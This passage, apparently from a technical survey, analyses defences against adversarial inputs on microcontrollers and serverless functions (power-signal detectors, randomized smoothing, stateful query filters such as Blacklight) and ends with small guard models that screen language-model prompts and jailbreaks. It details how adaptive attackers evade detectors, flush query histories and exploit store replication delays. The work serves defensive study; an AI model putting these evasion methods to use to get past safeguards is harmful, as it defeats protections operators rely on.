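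Some detectors remain too large for a microcontroller even after compression. *Efficient Adversarial Detection Frameworks for Vehicle-to-Microgrid Services in Edge Computing* (Omara and Kantarci, 2025) describes a detector for systems that connect electric vehicles to small power grids. Omara and Kantarci reduced its memory from 20 MB to 1.3 MB and its running time from 3.2 to 0.9 seconds.

### Power use and hardware counters

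A chip's power consumption depends slightly on the numbers it processes. In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) use this to detect adversarial inputs without looking inside the model. They put a 10-ohm resistor in the microcontroller's supply line and measured the voltage across it while the chip computed the model's last layer. Each recording has 5,000 samples and takes 10 KB.

Before deployment, they recorded about 100 harmless inputs for each class and chose one recording as a template. At run time, the detector filters out most of the noise, compares the new recording with the template for the predicted class, and raises an alarm if the similarity is too unusual. Storing full-size templates for ten classes would take another 100 KB of flash. Any change to the model or chip requires new templates, and ageing may also require them.

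The tests used two microcontrollers and three small models for digits, photographs and spoken commands. Across 318,400 inputs, the detector missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. Inference alone took 0.96 ms, and detection on the chip raised the total to about 2.6 ms. With an external recorder and a second microcontroller, the estimated total was 12.6 to 871 ms, depending on the connection between them.

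These results are excellent, but the 2.6 ms and the 40 misses may come from different recording setups. The detector relies on a signal at 26.25 MHz, for which a recorder normally needs at least 52.5 million samples a second. The external recorder takes 105 million, but the chips' own converters take only about 5 million and can at best pick up a shifted copy of the signal. The accuracy figures do not distinguish between the two setups.

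The statistical test is also ambiguous. The printed formula divides by $s/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the spread of the harmless readings and $n$ is the sample size. If $n$ is 100, the number of harmless readings, the test would flag nearly two thirds of harmless inputs at the chosen threshold, which contradicts the results. The reported results probably come from dividing by $s$ alone. The paper also doesn't state how many harmless inputs were tested. Even with no false alarms in 10,000 inputs, for example, the true rate could be as high as 0.03%.

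Hardware performance counters, which tally events such as memory accesses, offer a similar signal without the resistor. *VERA* (Chatterjee, Talapatra and colleagues, 2026) lets a device prove to a remote model owner that a counter value lies in the normal range without revealing the value. Checking a proof takes milliseconds, and the device can spread the work of producing proofs over a batch of inputs. The proof covers only the value the device committed to, so the owner still has to trust the device's measurement.

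### Rebuilding the input

Generative purification replaces the input with a cleaner version from a generative model. In diffusion purification, the device adds enough random noise to mask the attacker's changes, and a network trained to remove noise then restores the image in several steps. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much erases details that the classifier needs.

Each step is a pass through the denoising network, which is often larger than the classifier. If the two networks need the same compute per pass and the process takes 50 steps, each answer takes 51 times as much compute with purification as without it. An EU project on secure edge systems is working on versions that need less compute. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) includes a lightweight purifier for camera images, a diffusion-based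 one, and another for laser scanners.

### Randomized smoothing and its certificate

Randomized smoothing is the only filter described here with a proof of robustness. The device adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how far an attacker must move the input to change that answer.

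Suppose the model answers "cat" on a share $p$ of all noisy copies, and the attacker moves the input by a distance $r$, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The noisy copies of the two inputs follow normal distributions whose centres are $r/\sigma$ standard deviations apart. The definition of Gaussian DP uses the same comparison, with $\mu = r/\sigma$. Even the best possible test for telling the two distributions apart limits how much any model's answers can change, so the new share of "cat" answers is at least

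$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $z$. This stays above one half, and "cat" remains the most common answer, as long as

$$r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and $p = 0.99$, the certified radius is 0.58. An attacker who moves the input by less than that distance cannot change the answer, even with full knowledge of the model and the filter.

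The device can only estimate $p$ from a limited number of copies. If all $n$ copies give the same answer, $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$ with 99.9% confidence, provided the device chose the candidate answer from separate copies. With 100 copies the radius is 0.38, and with 1,000 it is 0.62. With fewer than ten copies, the device cannot guarantee any radius at this confidence level.

These radii are small. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, a radius of 0.38 allows a change of a quarter of an 8-bit step per value. For a 32 by 32 image it allows 1.7 steps, while a common test attack allows 8. The model must also cope with noisy inputs, which usually requires training on noisy images. More noise increases $\sigma$ but makes the images harder to classify, which lowers both accuracy and $p$.

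### Passes and running time in the two cases

The table's timings are based on an assumed 2 ms per pass of the 100,000-parameter model in Case A and 0.08 seconds per pass in Case B, which is about 4 billion multiplications at 50 billion a second. The separate detector is like RobustEdge's and takes images of 32 by 32 pixels in Case A and 224 by 224 in Case B.

| Filter | Extra model passes | Added time, Case A | Added time, Case B |
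|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding the pixels | 0 | about 0.2 ms | under 1 ms |
| Feature squeezing, three transformations | 3 | 6 ms | 0.24 s |
| Layer scores, one altered copy | 1, plus small networks | over 2 ms | over 0.08 s |
| Small separate detector | 0 | up to 0.1 s | about 6 ms |
| Power signal | 0 | about 1.6 ms | not available |
| Diffusion, 50 steps | 50 of similar size | 0.1 s | 4 s |
| Smoothing, 100 copies | about 100 | 0.2 s | 8 s |

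In Case A, even a small detector can need far more computation than the model it protects. RobustEdge's design needs about 6 million multiplications for a 32 by 32 image if its layers keep the full image resolution, which is 60 times as many as the model needs. Stopping after the detector's first layer cuts this to about 0.2 million. In Case B, the same design adds only about 7% to the computation.

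Smoothing needs little extra memory, because the device can process the copies one at a time and keep only a count for each class. In Case A, if a reading arrives every second, 100 copies would keep the processor busy a fifth of the time. That may be acceptable on mains power but would drain a battery quickly. In Case B, 1,000 copies would take 80 seconds, longer than the function's 60-second limit. At the 844 ms that Mukta and colleagues measured for ResNet50, even 100 copies would exceed the limit.

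Power monitoring does not suit Case B, because a serverless customer cannot put a resistor in the provider's machine, and other customers' workloads would disturb the signal.

### Attackers who know the filter

If a filter computes a score $s$, an adaptive attacker can look for a small change $v$ that minimises

$$-\ell(x + v, y) + \lambda\, s(x + v).$$

The first term pushes the model towards a wrong answer, the second keeps the detector's score low, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The attacker can still run this search when the filter rounds pixel values. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero, but the attacker can apply the rounding when computing the model's answer and ignore it when computing the gradient.

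Many detectors have failed against such attacks. According to Yang and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner got past several of them with specially designed losses. Yun and colleagues report that purification often fails too. They compared their own detector with five earlier ones, using an attack that adjusts each step so that progress on fooling the model does not undo progress on fooling the detector. They measured the share of inputs on which the model stayed right or the detector raised an alarm. With a false positive rate of 5% and changes of up to 8 steps per pixel, their detector scored 33.7%, one earlier detector scored 13.8%, and the other four scored 0%.

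A more direct attack on their combined score reduced this to between 20.7% and 23.4%, compared with 99.3% against ordinary PGD. The attacker still faces a trade-off, because changes that fool the model usually raise the reconstruction score. But an attacker with a copy of the model and the detector succeeds more than three times out of four.

The detector is more useful alongside a model trained on adversarial examples. One such model withstood 55.9% of adaptive attacks on its own and 83.1% with the detector. This combination suits small devices because adversarial training adds computation only before deployment.

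Paul and Zuzak's attacker knew the detection threshold and could see the detector's scores. The attacker started with a strong attack and weakened it until the alarm stopped. In 500 runs for each type of attack, the model's answer was correct again by the time it did. But the attacker never searched for an input that both fooled the model and produced a normal power signal. The power signal depends on the last layer's inputs, so a natural next test would add a term to the attack's objective that makes those inputs resemble those of the target class. Someone with the same type of chip could also learn to predict the signal.

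Mukta and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the filter. In Moitra and colleagues' experiments, a "white-box" attacker knew the classifier used to train the detector but did not attack the detector itself. An attacker who copies the 12 KB detector from a device could easily compute its gradients.

### How many alarms are real

Attacks are rare in most applications, so even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. In 10,000 inputs, it raises 0.95 true alarms on average and about 100 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

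$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.94\%.$$

| False positive rate | False alarms in 10,000 inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.19% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 49% |

Requiring two detectors to agree could help. If both have the rates above and their errors are independent, the combined false positive rate is 0.01%, detection is 90%, and about 47% of alarms are real. But the errors are probably correlated, since a blurred or noisy image may set off both detectors.

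Setting a very low false positive rate takes many harmless examples. Yun and colleagues sort the scores of $n$ harmless inputs and use the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the threshold for a false positive rate of $\alpha$. This needs at least 99 examples for a rate of 1% and at least 9,999 for 0.01%. Small samples also give unreliable thresholds. With 100 examples and a target of 5%, the actual rate exceeded 8.3% in about one trial in twenty.

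Conditions after deployment can have a much larger effect. With its threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, the detector flagged 35% of images with strong random noise and 79% of coarsely pixelated ones. Setting a new threshold on similar images brought the rate back to about 5%, but the device's owner must first notice the change and collect harmless examples.

Noise can make a detector unreliable even when the model stays accurate. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026) studied systems in which a device runs a model's first layers and sends the results to a server. All but the most extreme transmission noise lowered the model's accuracy by less than one point, but noise raised one detector's false positive rate from 0.4% to 30.1%. About half of the test inputs were attacks, so 99.6% of the alarms were real without noise.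 If one input in 10,000 were an attack, 2.3% of the alarms would be real without noise and 0.03% with it.

### Acting on an alarm

Rejecting the input is the simplest response and often a reasonable one for a web service, where the user can try again. In the example with a 1% false positive rate, the detector rejects about 105 harmless inputs for every attack it stops, so rejection is worthwhile only if acting on an attack does at least 105 times as much harm as refusing a harmless input. That may be true for a door lock, but probably not for a photo app.

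A device can also defer the decision by taking another reading, asking a person or running a check that needs more compute. If it runs 100 smoothed copies only on the 1% of inputs that a lightweight detector flags, this adds about one pass per input on average. It cannot catch attacks that the first detector misses. The device also has to meet its deadline in the slow case, not only on average.

Human review is practical only when there are few alarms. At one reading a second, a false positive rate of 1% produces 864 false alarms a day. If each reading is a 3 KB image, saving a day's false alarms takes 2.6 MB, more than twice the flash in Case A.

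Some devices have to keep working, so they need a fallback. A thermostat can hold its last setting, and a vehicle can slow down or use another sensor. Pikoulis and colleagues include infrared as a fallback for ordinary cameras. A second sensor helps most when one change to the scene cannot fool both sensors. Switching to another model with the same camera is a weaker fallback, because adversarial examples often work on several models.

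The designer must also choose whether the device waits for the detector. Paul and Zuzak describe a gated mode, which holds back the answer until the check finishes, and a passive mode, which releases it immediately and raises an alarm later. The passive mode adds almost no delay and suits logging or slow processes that the device can reverse, but it does not suit opening a lock, because the alarm could come after the lock has opened.

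An attacker may also trigger alarms on purpose. If every alarm stops the machine, a noisy or pixelated image may be enough to stop it, even without fooling the model. The fallback therefore has to be safe and usable for long periods. Limiting how often one sender can trigger the fallback would help, but this requires a record of earlier inputs.

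## Filtering that compares an input with earlier ones

A stateful filter can stop an attacker's search before it produces a finished adversarial example. But it needs a recent, complete history of earlier inputs to be available for every request, which is hard to provide on a small device or in a serverless function.

### Why attackers send similar queries

An attacker who sees only the model's answers has to estimate from queries how each pixel affects the loss. One way is to use the method of zeroth-order training on the image $x$ instead of the parameters. With a random direction $u$ and a small distance $s$, two queries give the estimate

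$$\text{slope along } u \approx \frac{\ell(x + su) - \ell(x - su)}{2s}.$$

A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so a good estimate of the whole gradient takes many such pairs. The attacker then moves the image slightly and starts again.

If the service returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that already gets the wrong label and move it gradually towards the original, checking that the label stays wrong. Probing the boundary between two labels in this way also takes many similar queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed detecting attacks by looking for such queries. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) measured the similarity on ImageNet photographs and found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of harmless images.

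### Attacks that a history cannot reveal

A filter that compares inputs with earlier ones does not detect an attack prepared offline, on a copy of the model or on a substitute trained for the same task. The filter receives only the finished image, which does not resemble anything in its history.

Keeping a history of inputs also does not help against an attacker who will accept any misclassified image. Chen and colleagues point out that their classifier was 92% accurate, so an attacker could expect to find one after trying about 13 ordinary images.

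Chen and colleagues suggest adding ensemble adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples made for several other models. In their test, it reduced the success rate of one strong attack prepared on a substitute model from 59.1% to 16.4%, but the error rate on harmless images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

Some attackers start on a substitute model and finish with queries to the real one. Li, Shan and colleagues tested their filter against two such attacks. Even with the substitute, the attacks needed more than 1,200 queries on average, and the filter detected both after two queries.

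### A history for each account

Chen and colleagues' filter keeps a separate history of queries for each account. A small neural network converts every image into 256 numbers, with similar images getting similar numbers. For each new query, the filter finds the 50 most similar earlier queries and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the filter treats the account as an attacker's. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter would flag 0.1% of harmless training images.

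After each detection, the operator bans the account and clears its history. The attacker can open another account and continue, so the filter makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. One standard attack always succeeded, after 14,720 queries on average, but it triggered 288 detections, so it would have needed about that many accounts. The most effective variant that Chen and colleagues designed to evade the filter still triggered 97 detections.

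An attacker can also use one account and wait for the history to expire. If the filter keeps queries for 100 hours, 97 waits take more than a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push them out by sending 10,000 unrelated images. Chen and colleagues assumed a price of \$1.50 per 1,000 queries, so doing this 97 times would cost about \$1,500. An attacker who can pay that can get past a history limited by count much sooner than one limited by time.

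### Blacklight

Blacklight, the filter that Li, Shan and colleagues designed, compares each query with those from all accounts. It processes an image in four steps:

1. **Quantise.** Add a secret random offset to each pixel value, wrapping round at 255, and round the result down to a multiple of 50. Small changes then usually disappear.
2. **Hash.** Write the values in one long row and slide a window of 20 values along it, one position at a time. Compute a secure hash of each window, using another secret value. A 32 by 32 colour image gives 3,053 hashes.
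3. **Select.** Keep the 50 numerically largest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. **Compare.** Look for an earlier fingerprint that shares more than 25 of these hashes. If there is one, reject the query.

Choosing the largest hashes selects the same windows in two similar images without comparing the images themselves. If the attacker changes a tenth of the windows, about 45 of the 50 hashes still match on average. If the attacker instead moves every value by 1, each value has about a 2.4% chance of crossing a rounding boundary. A window of 20 values then stays the same with probability $0.976^{20}$, or about 62%, so about 31 of the 50 hashes still match. The secret offset and hashes prevent the attacker from predicting which windows will be selected.

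Blacklight finds matches using an index that maps each hash to the queries that contain it. It looks up the new image's 50 hashes and counts how often each earlier query appears in the results. The lookup takes about the same time however many queries the index holds.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks on four image tasks, with up to 100,000 queries per attempt. Blacklight detected every attempt. It caught 64% to 95% of the individual queries in the Boundary attack and more than 96% in each of the other attacks. On average, it first detected an attempt after 2 to 8 queries, or 18 to 42 for the Boundary attack. When Blacklight rejected every query it detected, no attempt succeeded.

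With the same settings, Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless test images. It flagged 0.37% of the images in a stream of one million ImageNet photographs and 1.74% of frames from videos of faces. Li, Shan and colleagues had first removed exact duplicates from the video frames. A real service receives duplicates, for example when a user's app retries a failed request, and Blacklight would reject them. The operator can avoid this by storing the answer to each input and returning it when the input is repeated, which gives an attacker no new information.

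Blacklight did much worse in a later retest. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Query Provenance Analysis* that it missed most of the queries in two attacks. The table shows the share of attack queries it caught.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, original test | CIFAR-10, retest | ImageNet, original test | ImageNet, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 98.3% | 97% | 99.4% | 98% |
| HSJA | 97.1% | 95% | 98.7% | 95% |
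| QEBA | 96.9% | 95% | 98.3% | 94% |
| Boundary | 64.4% | 21% | 95.1% | 3% |
| SurFree | 96.8% | 7% | 97.6% | 5% |

The attacker's goal probably explains much of the difference. In the original test, every attacker had to produce one particular wrong label. In the retest, the Boundary and SurFree attackers could produce any wrong label, which is easier. Without a defence, SurFree needed an average of 167 queries on CIFAR-10 in the retest, compared with 1,396 in the original test. The near-perfect original results therefore do not hold for attackers with an easier goal.

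### Storage and running time

Storing fifty 32-byte hashes per query takes 1.6 KB, so a million queries take 1.6 GB, plus the index's overhead. A service with 10,000 requests a day needs only 16 MB for a day's history. Li, Shan and colleagues mention Facebook's 300 million images a day, whose hashes would take 480 GB.

With a million stored fingerprints, Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds to check a small image on a desktop computer, while the model took 50 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Chen and colleagues' filter compares each new query with every earlier one, so it took about 12 seconds to check a query when Li, Shan and colleagues put a million queries into one account.

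Hashing takes 99% of Blacklight's time, so large images take much longer. A 224 by 224 image, as in Case B, has about 150,000 windows of 50 values, the window size Blacklight uses for images this large. A graphics processor reportedly gives a 20-fold speed-up, to 20 milliseconds, which implies about 400 milliseconds on the desktop's main processor. That is five times the 80 milliseconds assumed for the model in Case B. Moving the window 25 positions at a time cuts the number of hashes to about 6,000. In tests on small images, larger steps had little effect on detection.

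In Case A, 64 KB of the chip's memory would hold 40 fingerprints. At one reading a second, that covers 40 seconds. An attacker could put 40 unrelated readings between consecutive attack queries, which would lengthen an attack of 1,205 queries from 20 minutes to about 14 hours.

The chip could keep 8 bytes of each hash instead of 32, which would make room for 163 fingerprints, and accidental matches would still be extremely rare. It should keep the last 8 bytes, because the 50 largest hashes all begin with similar bytes. Computing the hashes is a bigger problem than storing them. If each hash takes 10,000 processor cycles, computing 3,053 of them takes about half a second at 64 MHz, while the model takes about 2 milliseconds to run. Moving the window 20 positions at a time reduces the hashing time to about 24 milliseconds.

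Even then, a stateful filter is a poor match for most microcontrollers. Someone who holds the device may be able to copy the model and search for adversarial inputs offline, bypassing the filter. A sensor that watches an unchanging scene also produces nearly identical inputs all day, and Blacklight would flag many of them.

### A shared store for serverless functions

The function in Case B has to keep its fingerprints in an external store. All instances must share this store because the platform may send two similar queries to different instances. Li, Shan and colleagues ran Blacklight on one computer, so their times don't include network delay.

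**Latency.** If a round trip to the store takes 1 millisecond, 50 lookups take 50 milliseconds when sent one after another, but little more than 1 millisecond when sent as a batch. The replicated counter that ElephantDP uses for privacy budgets took 1.4 to 3.1 milliseconds, so a few milliseconds is a reasonable estimate of the latency within one data centre. The function can run the model while it waits, as long as it holds back the answer until the check finishes.

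With a simple key-value database, each query takes 50 reads and 50 writes. At 10,000 requests a day, that is a million operations, which matters if the provider charges for each one. A small permanent server that holds the whole index could do the counting itself and would need only one 1.6 KB message per query. But the operator would pay for the server even when no requests arrive, and avoiding that is part of the reason for using serverless functions.

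**Consistency.** If two instances receive similar queries at the same moment and both search the store before either has saved its fingerprint, neither finds a match and both answer. An attacker can easily exploit this by sending all the queries for one slope estimate at once, since none of them depends on another's answer. The function should therefore save its fingerprint before it searches for others. At least one of the two instances will then find a match, provided every search includes all completed writes. Many databases copy new data to their replicas with a delay, so a search can miss recent writes. If the delay is 100 milliseconds, an attacker who sends 30 queries a second gets about three answers before the filter can detect a match, and one with many accounts gets more.

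When the store does not respond, the function can either answer without the check or refuse. Answering gives an attacker a reason to overload the store, but refusing means that a fault in the filter stops the whole service. As a compromise, the function can use whatever history the instance has in memory and strictly limit the number of answers until the store recovers. The lookup also needs a short time limit, or a slow store could use up the function's 60 seconds.

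The store also contains information about users' inputs, so it creates a privacy risk of its own.

### What an incomplete history misses

An operator might save money by giving each instance its own history or by storing only a random sample of queries. Suppose that all of an attacker's queries are similar enough to match each other, and that the filter can see a share $s$ of the earlier ones. After $j$ attack queries, the next one escapes with probability $(1-s)^j$. The average number of answers that the attacker gets before the history is reset is

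$$\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} (1-s)^j = \frac{1}{s}.$$

With a complete history, the attacker gets one answer. If the platform spreads queries at random over 100 instances with separate histories, $s$ is 1% and the attacker gets about 100 answers, one from each instance. Storing a random 1% of queries has the same effect.

Each reset lets the attacker resume. In an earlier version of their *Blacklight* paper, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) tested attackers who stop at every rejection and continue after the next reset. The fastest attack needed 1,092 resets on average and 1,125 queries in total, so it gained about one answer per reset. With daily resets, the attack would take about three years. The table combines this result with the formula above.

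| History | Share visible | Answers per reset | Time with daily resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared store | 100% | 1 | 1,092 days |
| 10 separate instances, or a 10% sample | 10% | 10 | 109 days |
| 100 separate instances, or a 1% sample | 1% | 100 | 11 days |

If the instance shuts down every hour and its history is lost, the filter delays this attack by only about 46 days, even when there is just one instance. Attacks that need fewer queries finish sooner. At one answer a day, an attack of 167 queries would take five and a half months. These estimates overstate the delay because they assume that all attack queries match each other, which is not true of real attacks.

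Deleting each fingerprint 24 hours after it arrives is safer than clearing the whole store once a day. With a daily reset, an attacker can avoid a match by sending one query just before midnight and a similar one just after.

### Detection and false alarms

A filter that tolerates larger differences between queries catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive limits on this trade-off. In their simplest model, the filter rounds each value to the nearest whole number and flags a query only if all its rounded values match those of an earlier one. The attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\beta$ to each value. If $q$ is the probability that the noise moves at least one value by more than half a step, and $\alpha_{\text{fp}}$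 is the false positive rate, the detection rate is at most

$$1 - q\,(1 - \alpha_{\text{fp}}).$$

For a single value, $q = 2 - 2\Phi(0.5/\beta)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function used for randomized smoothing. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a false positive rate of 1%, the limit is 69%. Doubling the noise to $\beta = 1$ lowers the limit to 39%. Keeping $\beta$ at 0.5 and allowing a false positive rate of 10% raises it only to 71%.

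For more than one value, the printed formula uses the probability that the noise moves all of them out of their steps. Moving even one out of its step prevents a match, so the true limit is much lower. For a small image with 3,072 values and $\beta = 0.2$, the true limit is barely above the false positive rate. A filter that requires the whole image to match is therefore very fragile. Blacklight avoids this by comparing short windows and requiring only about half the hashes to match.

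Hooda and colleagues also prove a limit for more general filters, but it rules out very little when the noise is small. Their measurements are better evidence. They tested the fingerprints of Blacklight and of PIHA, a similar filter, mostly on a million images from each of two datasets. Higher detection rates always came with more false positives, and larger noise made the trade-off worse. But larger noise also gives the attacker a poorer estimate of the slope, so each step of the attack makes less progress.

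Li, Shan and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they allowed attackers to change an image by up to four times the usual amount. At the largest changes, Blacklight detected 40% of Boundary attacks. Requiring more than 15 matching hashes instead of 25 raised this to 95%, but detection of HSJA stayed at 40%. The false positive rate rose from 0.0% to 0.74%, so a service that receives 10,000 harmless requests a day would reject 74 of them.

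### Adaptive attacks and the replies

An adaptive attacker can learn something from each rejection about which inputs the filter treats as too similar, and use this to avoid detection. Feng and colleagues reported in 2023 that such attacks raised the success rate against several stateful filters from near 0% to near 100%. Li, Shan and colleagues had tested Blacklight against attackers who knew its window size and rounding, and none succeeded, but those tests turned out to be too weak.

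An operator can reveal less by delaying its response to a detected attack. Chen and colleagues suggest banning an account some time after detection, so that the attacker cannot tell which query led to the ban. But the attacker gets more answers in the meantime. Blacklight rejects queries immediately, which withholds those answers but reveals exactly where the limit lies.

Li, Zhang and colleagues responded with query provenance analysis, which judges groups of queries instead of pairs. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the similarity is very low, and adds up the similarities in each connected group. Suppose an attacker keeps every similarity at 0.4, below the limit of 0.5 that would flag a pair. After 100 links the group's score is 40, while two loosely similar holiday photos might score 0.2. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high scores, and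 a small neural network then checks whether their links look like those of an attack.

Adaptive attacks succeeded 4.08% of the time against this method, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. It caught an average of 96% of the queries in ordinary attacks and flagged 0.04% of harmless queries. These results are promising, but the adaptive attacks exploit filters that compare pairs of queries, and an attacker who targets the grouping might do better. The method needs about 20 queries to detect an attack, while Blacklight needed about five in the same tests.

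*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a detector that uses the model's answers as well as the inputs. The first phase groups similar queries, using randomised rounding and randomly chosen windows. Once a group has 15 queries, the second phase examines how the model's probability for one label changes from query to query. An attacker chooses new queries based on earlier answers, so the probabilities tend to follow a trend. The probabilities for similar pictures from a security camera should vary more randomly.

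The second phase uses the Ljung–Box test. If $r_k$ is the correlation between probabilities $k$ queries apart in a group of $n$, the test computes

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h} \frac{r_k^2}{n-k}$$

for gaps of up to $h$ queries. With $n = 15$ and $h = 1$, a correlation of 0.7 gives $Q = 8.9$, which would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. A correlation of 0.2 gives 0.7, which would occur 39% of the time. The filter raises an alarm when this chance is below 2.5%.

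The average true positive rate was 1.00 on both image datasets. The average false positive rate was 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet, with a maximum of 0.09 for one attack. The paper defines the false positive rate in two ways. If it is the share of harmless images that trigger alarms, a rate of 6% means 420 false alarms in a test with 7,000 harmless images. If it is the share of flagged queries that are harmless, the same rate means only about 3 false alarms for every 50 attack queries caught.

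This test also shuffled the camera pictures, which removed any natural trend, such as the light fading in the evening. In a separate test with consecutive pictures, the filter flagged none of 100 sequences, while Blacklight flagged between 96 and 100 of them. This is good evidence that the second phase helps, though other cameras may produce stronger trends.

The evidence that the first phase stops adaptive attacks is weaker. None succeeded in 50,000 queries, but Lee and colleagues used only 20 images from each dataset. Their adaptive attacks also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, so these attacks were probably weaker than the ones Li, Zhang and colleagues used.

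The table compares the costs of the four filters. The times come from different computers, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Filter | Memory | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.5 GB for a million queries | about 12 s with a million stored |
| Blacklight | 1.6 GB for a million queries | 4 to 8 ms for small images |
| Query provenance analysis | most suspicious groups in memory, the rest on disk | up to 11 times faster than Blacklight or PIHA |
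| Two-phase detector | up to 25 MB in tests | 2 ms for small images, 5 ms for large ones |

The two-phase detector saves memory with Bloom filters, compact tables that record whether an item has probably appeared before. At the 5% error rate that Lee and colleagues chose, each window takes about 6.2 bits instead of the 256 bits of a full hash. A 64 KB Bloom filter could hold the windows of about 1,870 small images, compared with 40 Blacklight fingerprints in the same space. But a full filter wrongly matches 5% of new windows. With 75 windows per large image and a threshold of 7 matches, about 3% of unrelated images would pass to the second phase by chance.

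The two-phase detector and query provenance analysis both depend more on a complete history than Blacklight does. If the platform spreads an attack of 1,205 queries over 100 instances with separate histories, each instance receives about 12. The two-phase detector needs at least 15 queries before it can raise an alarm, and query provenance analysis needs about 20. On a serverless platform, either method would need the shared store to detect most attacks.

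## Filtering prompts with a smaller model than the one protected

A harmful request to a language model can be one ordinary sentence, without the altered pixels that an image filter detects or the repetition that shows up in a query history. A filter has to classify such a request by its meaning, which usually takes another language model. Attackers may also use a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

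### What each kind of filter costs

A language model processes text as tokens (words or parts of words) and does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Checking $T$ tokens with a filter of $N$ parameters therefore takes about $2NT$ operations. At $b$ bits per parameter, the filter takes $Nb/8$ bytes of memory.

The separate filter that needs the least memory and compute is a small classifier with millions of parameters, which outputs only a score. A guard model is a complete language model, usually with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, that outputs a verdict such as "unsafe" and often the type of harm. Many guard models take the list of forbidden content as part of their input, so a developer can change the list without retraining the model.

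A probe is a tiny classifier that takes the protected model's activations as input. It adds almost no arithmetic because the model has already processed the text. A cascade runs a low-compute check on every prompt and sends only the doubtful ones to a check that uses more compute.

Suppose a guard and the main model each have a billion parameters, and the main model answers a 100-token prompt with 300 tokens. Checking the prompt adds 25% to the computation, and checking the whole exchange adds 100%. The user mostly notices the prompt check, because the app has to finish it before showing the first word.

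### Guard models made for phones

*LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) put a classifier with 15 million parameters in front of seven small language models on Android phones. The classifier took about 135 milliseconds per prompt, averaged over three phones. It classified 97.75% of prompts correctly on a test set drawn from the same data as its training examples. On 170 harmful prompts from other collections, and on jailbreak versions of them, it detected about 94%. Those collections contain no harmless prompts, so the 94% doesn't measure how often the classifier wrongly blocks them.

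The filter is meant to protect people who download a compressed model that no longer refuses harmful requests, perhaps because someone tampered with it. But a phone's owner can run the model in another app without the filter, so a filter on the phone is more useful for shared devices, or when the harmful text comes from someone other than the owner.

*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes a full guard model that Meta built for phones by compressing one with 1.5 billion parameters. Meta removed 4 of the original's 16 layers, narrowed the rest and stored the weights in 4 bits. The guard only needs to output 20 different tokens, so Meta also cut its output layer from 263 million parameters to 41,000. These steps reduced the model's size from 2.8 GB to 440 MB. Training it to imitate a guard with 8 billion parameters recovered some of the lost accuracy. On a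 phone's main processor, the guard produced its first token within 2.5 seconds.

The compressed guard flagged 8.4% of harmless English test items, while the 8-billion-parameter guard flagged 4.0%. In German, the rates were 13.5% and 3.2%. At the 8.4% rate, someone who sends 50 harmless messages a day would have about four refused, although everyday messages are probably easier to classify than the test items.

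The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guards with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On seven sets of English prompts, the smallest had an average F1 score of 88.1 and the largest 90.0. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. These averages use whichever of two strictness settings did better on each set, but a deployed service has to choose one. With the strict setting throughout, the averages are 84.7 and 86.2. WildGuard, an older guard with 7 billion parameters, scored 85.8. The smallest Qwen guard therefore scored slightly below the best large ones, with less than a tenth of their parameters.

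A guard model's test scores may not carry over to a new application. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compared six guard models and found that using them without retraining was unreliable across tasks. Current guards are also slow. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that they take on the order of seconds on an ordinary processor.

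Guards that write out their reasoning are slower still. *MobileGrail* (2026) describes guards that check both screenshots and text for phone agents, which operate apps on a user's behalf. On a phone with a flagship processor, a version with 1.6 billion parameters took a median of 5.64 seconds and used 1.10 GiB of memory. A version with 2 billion parameters took 4.70 seconds and used 3.67 GiB. Training a guard to give shorter reasons reduced the average delay by 19.4% but raised the false positive rate to 14.3%.

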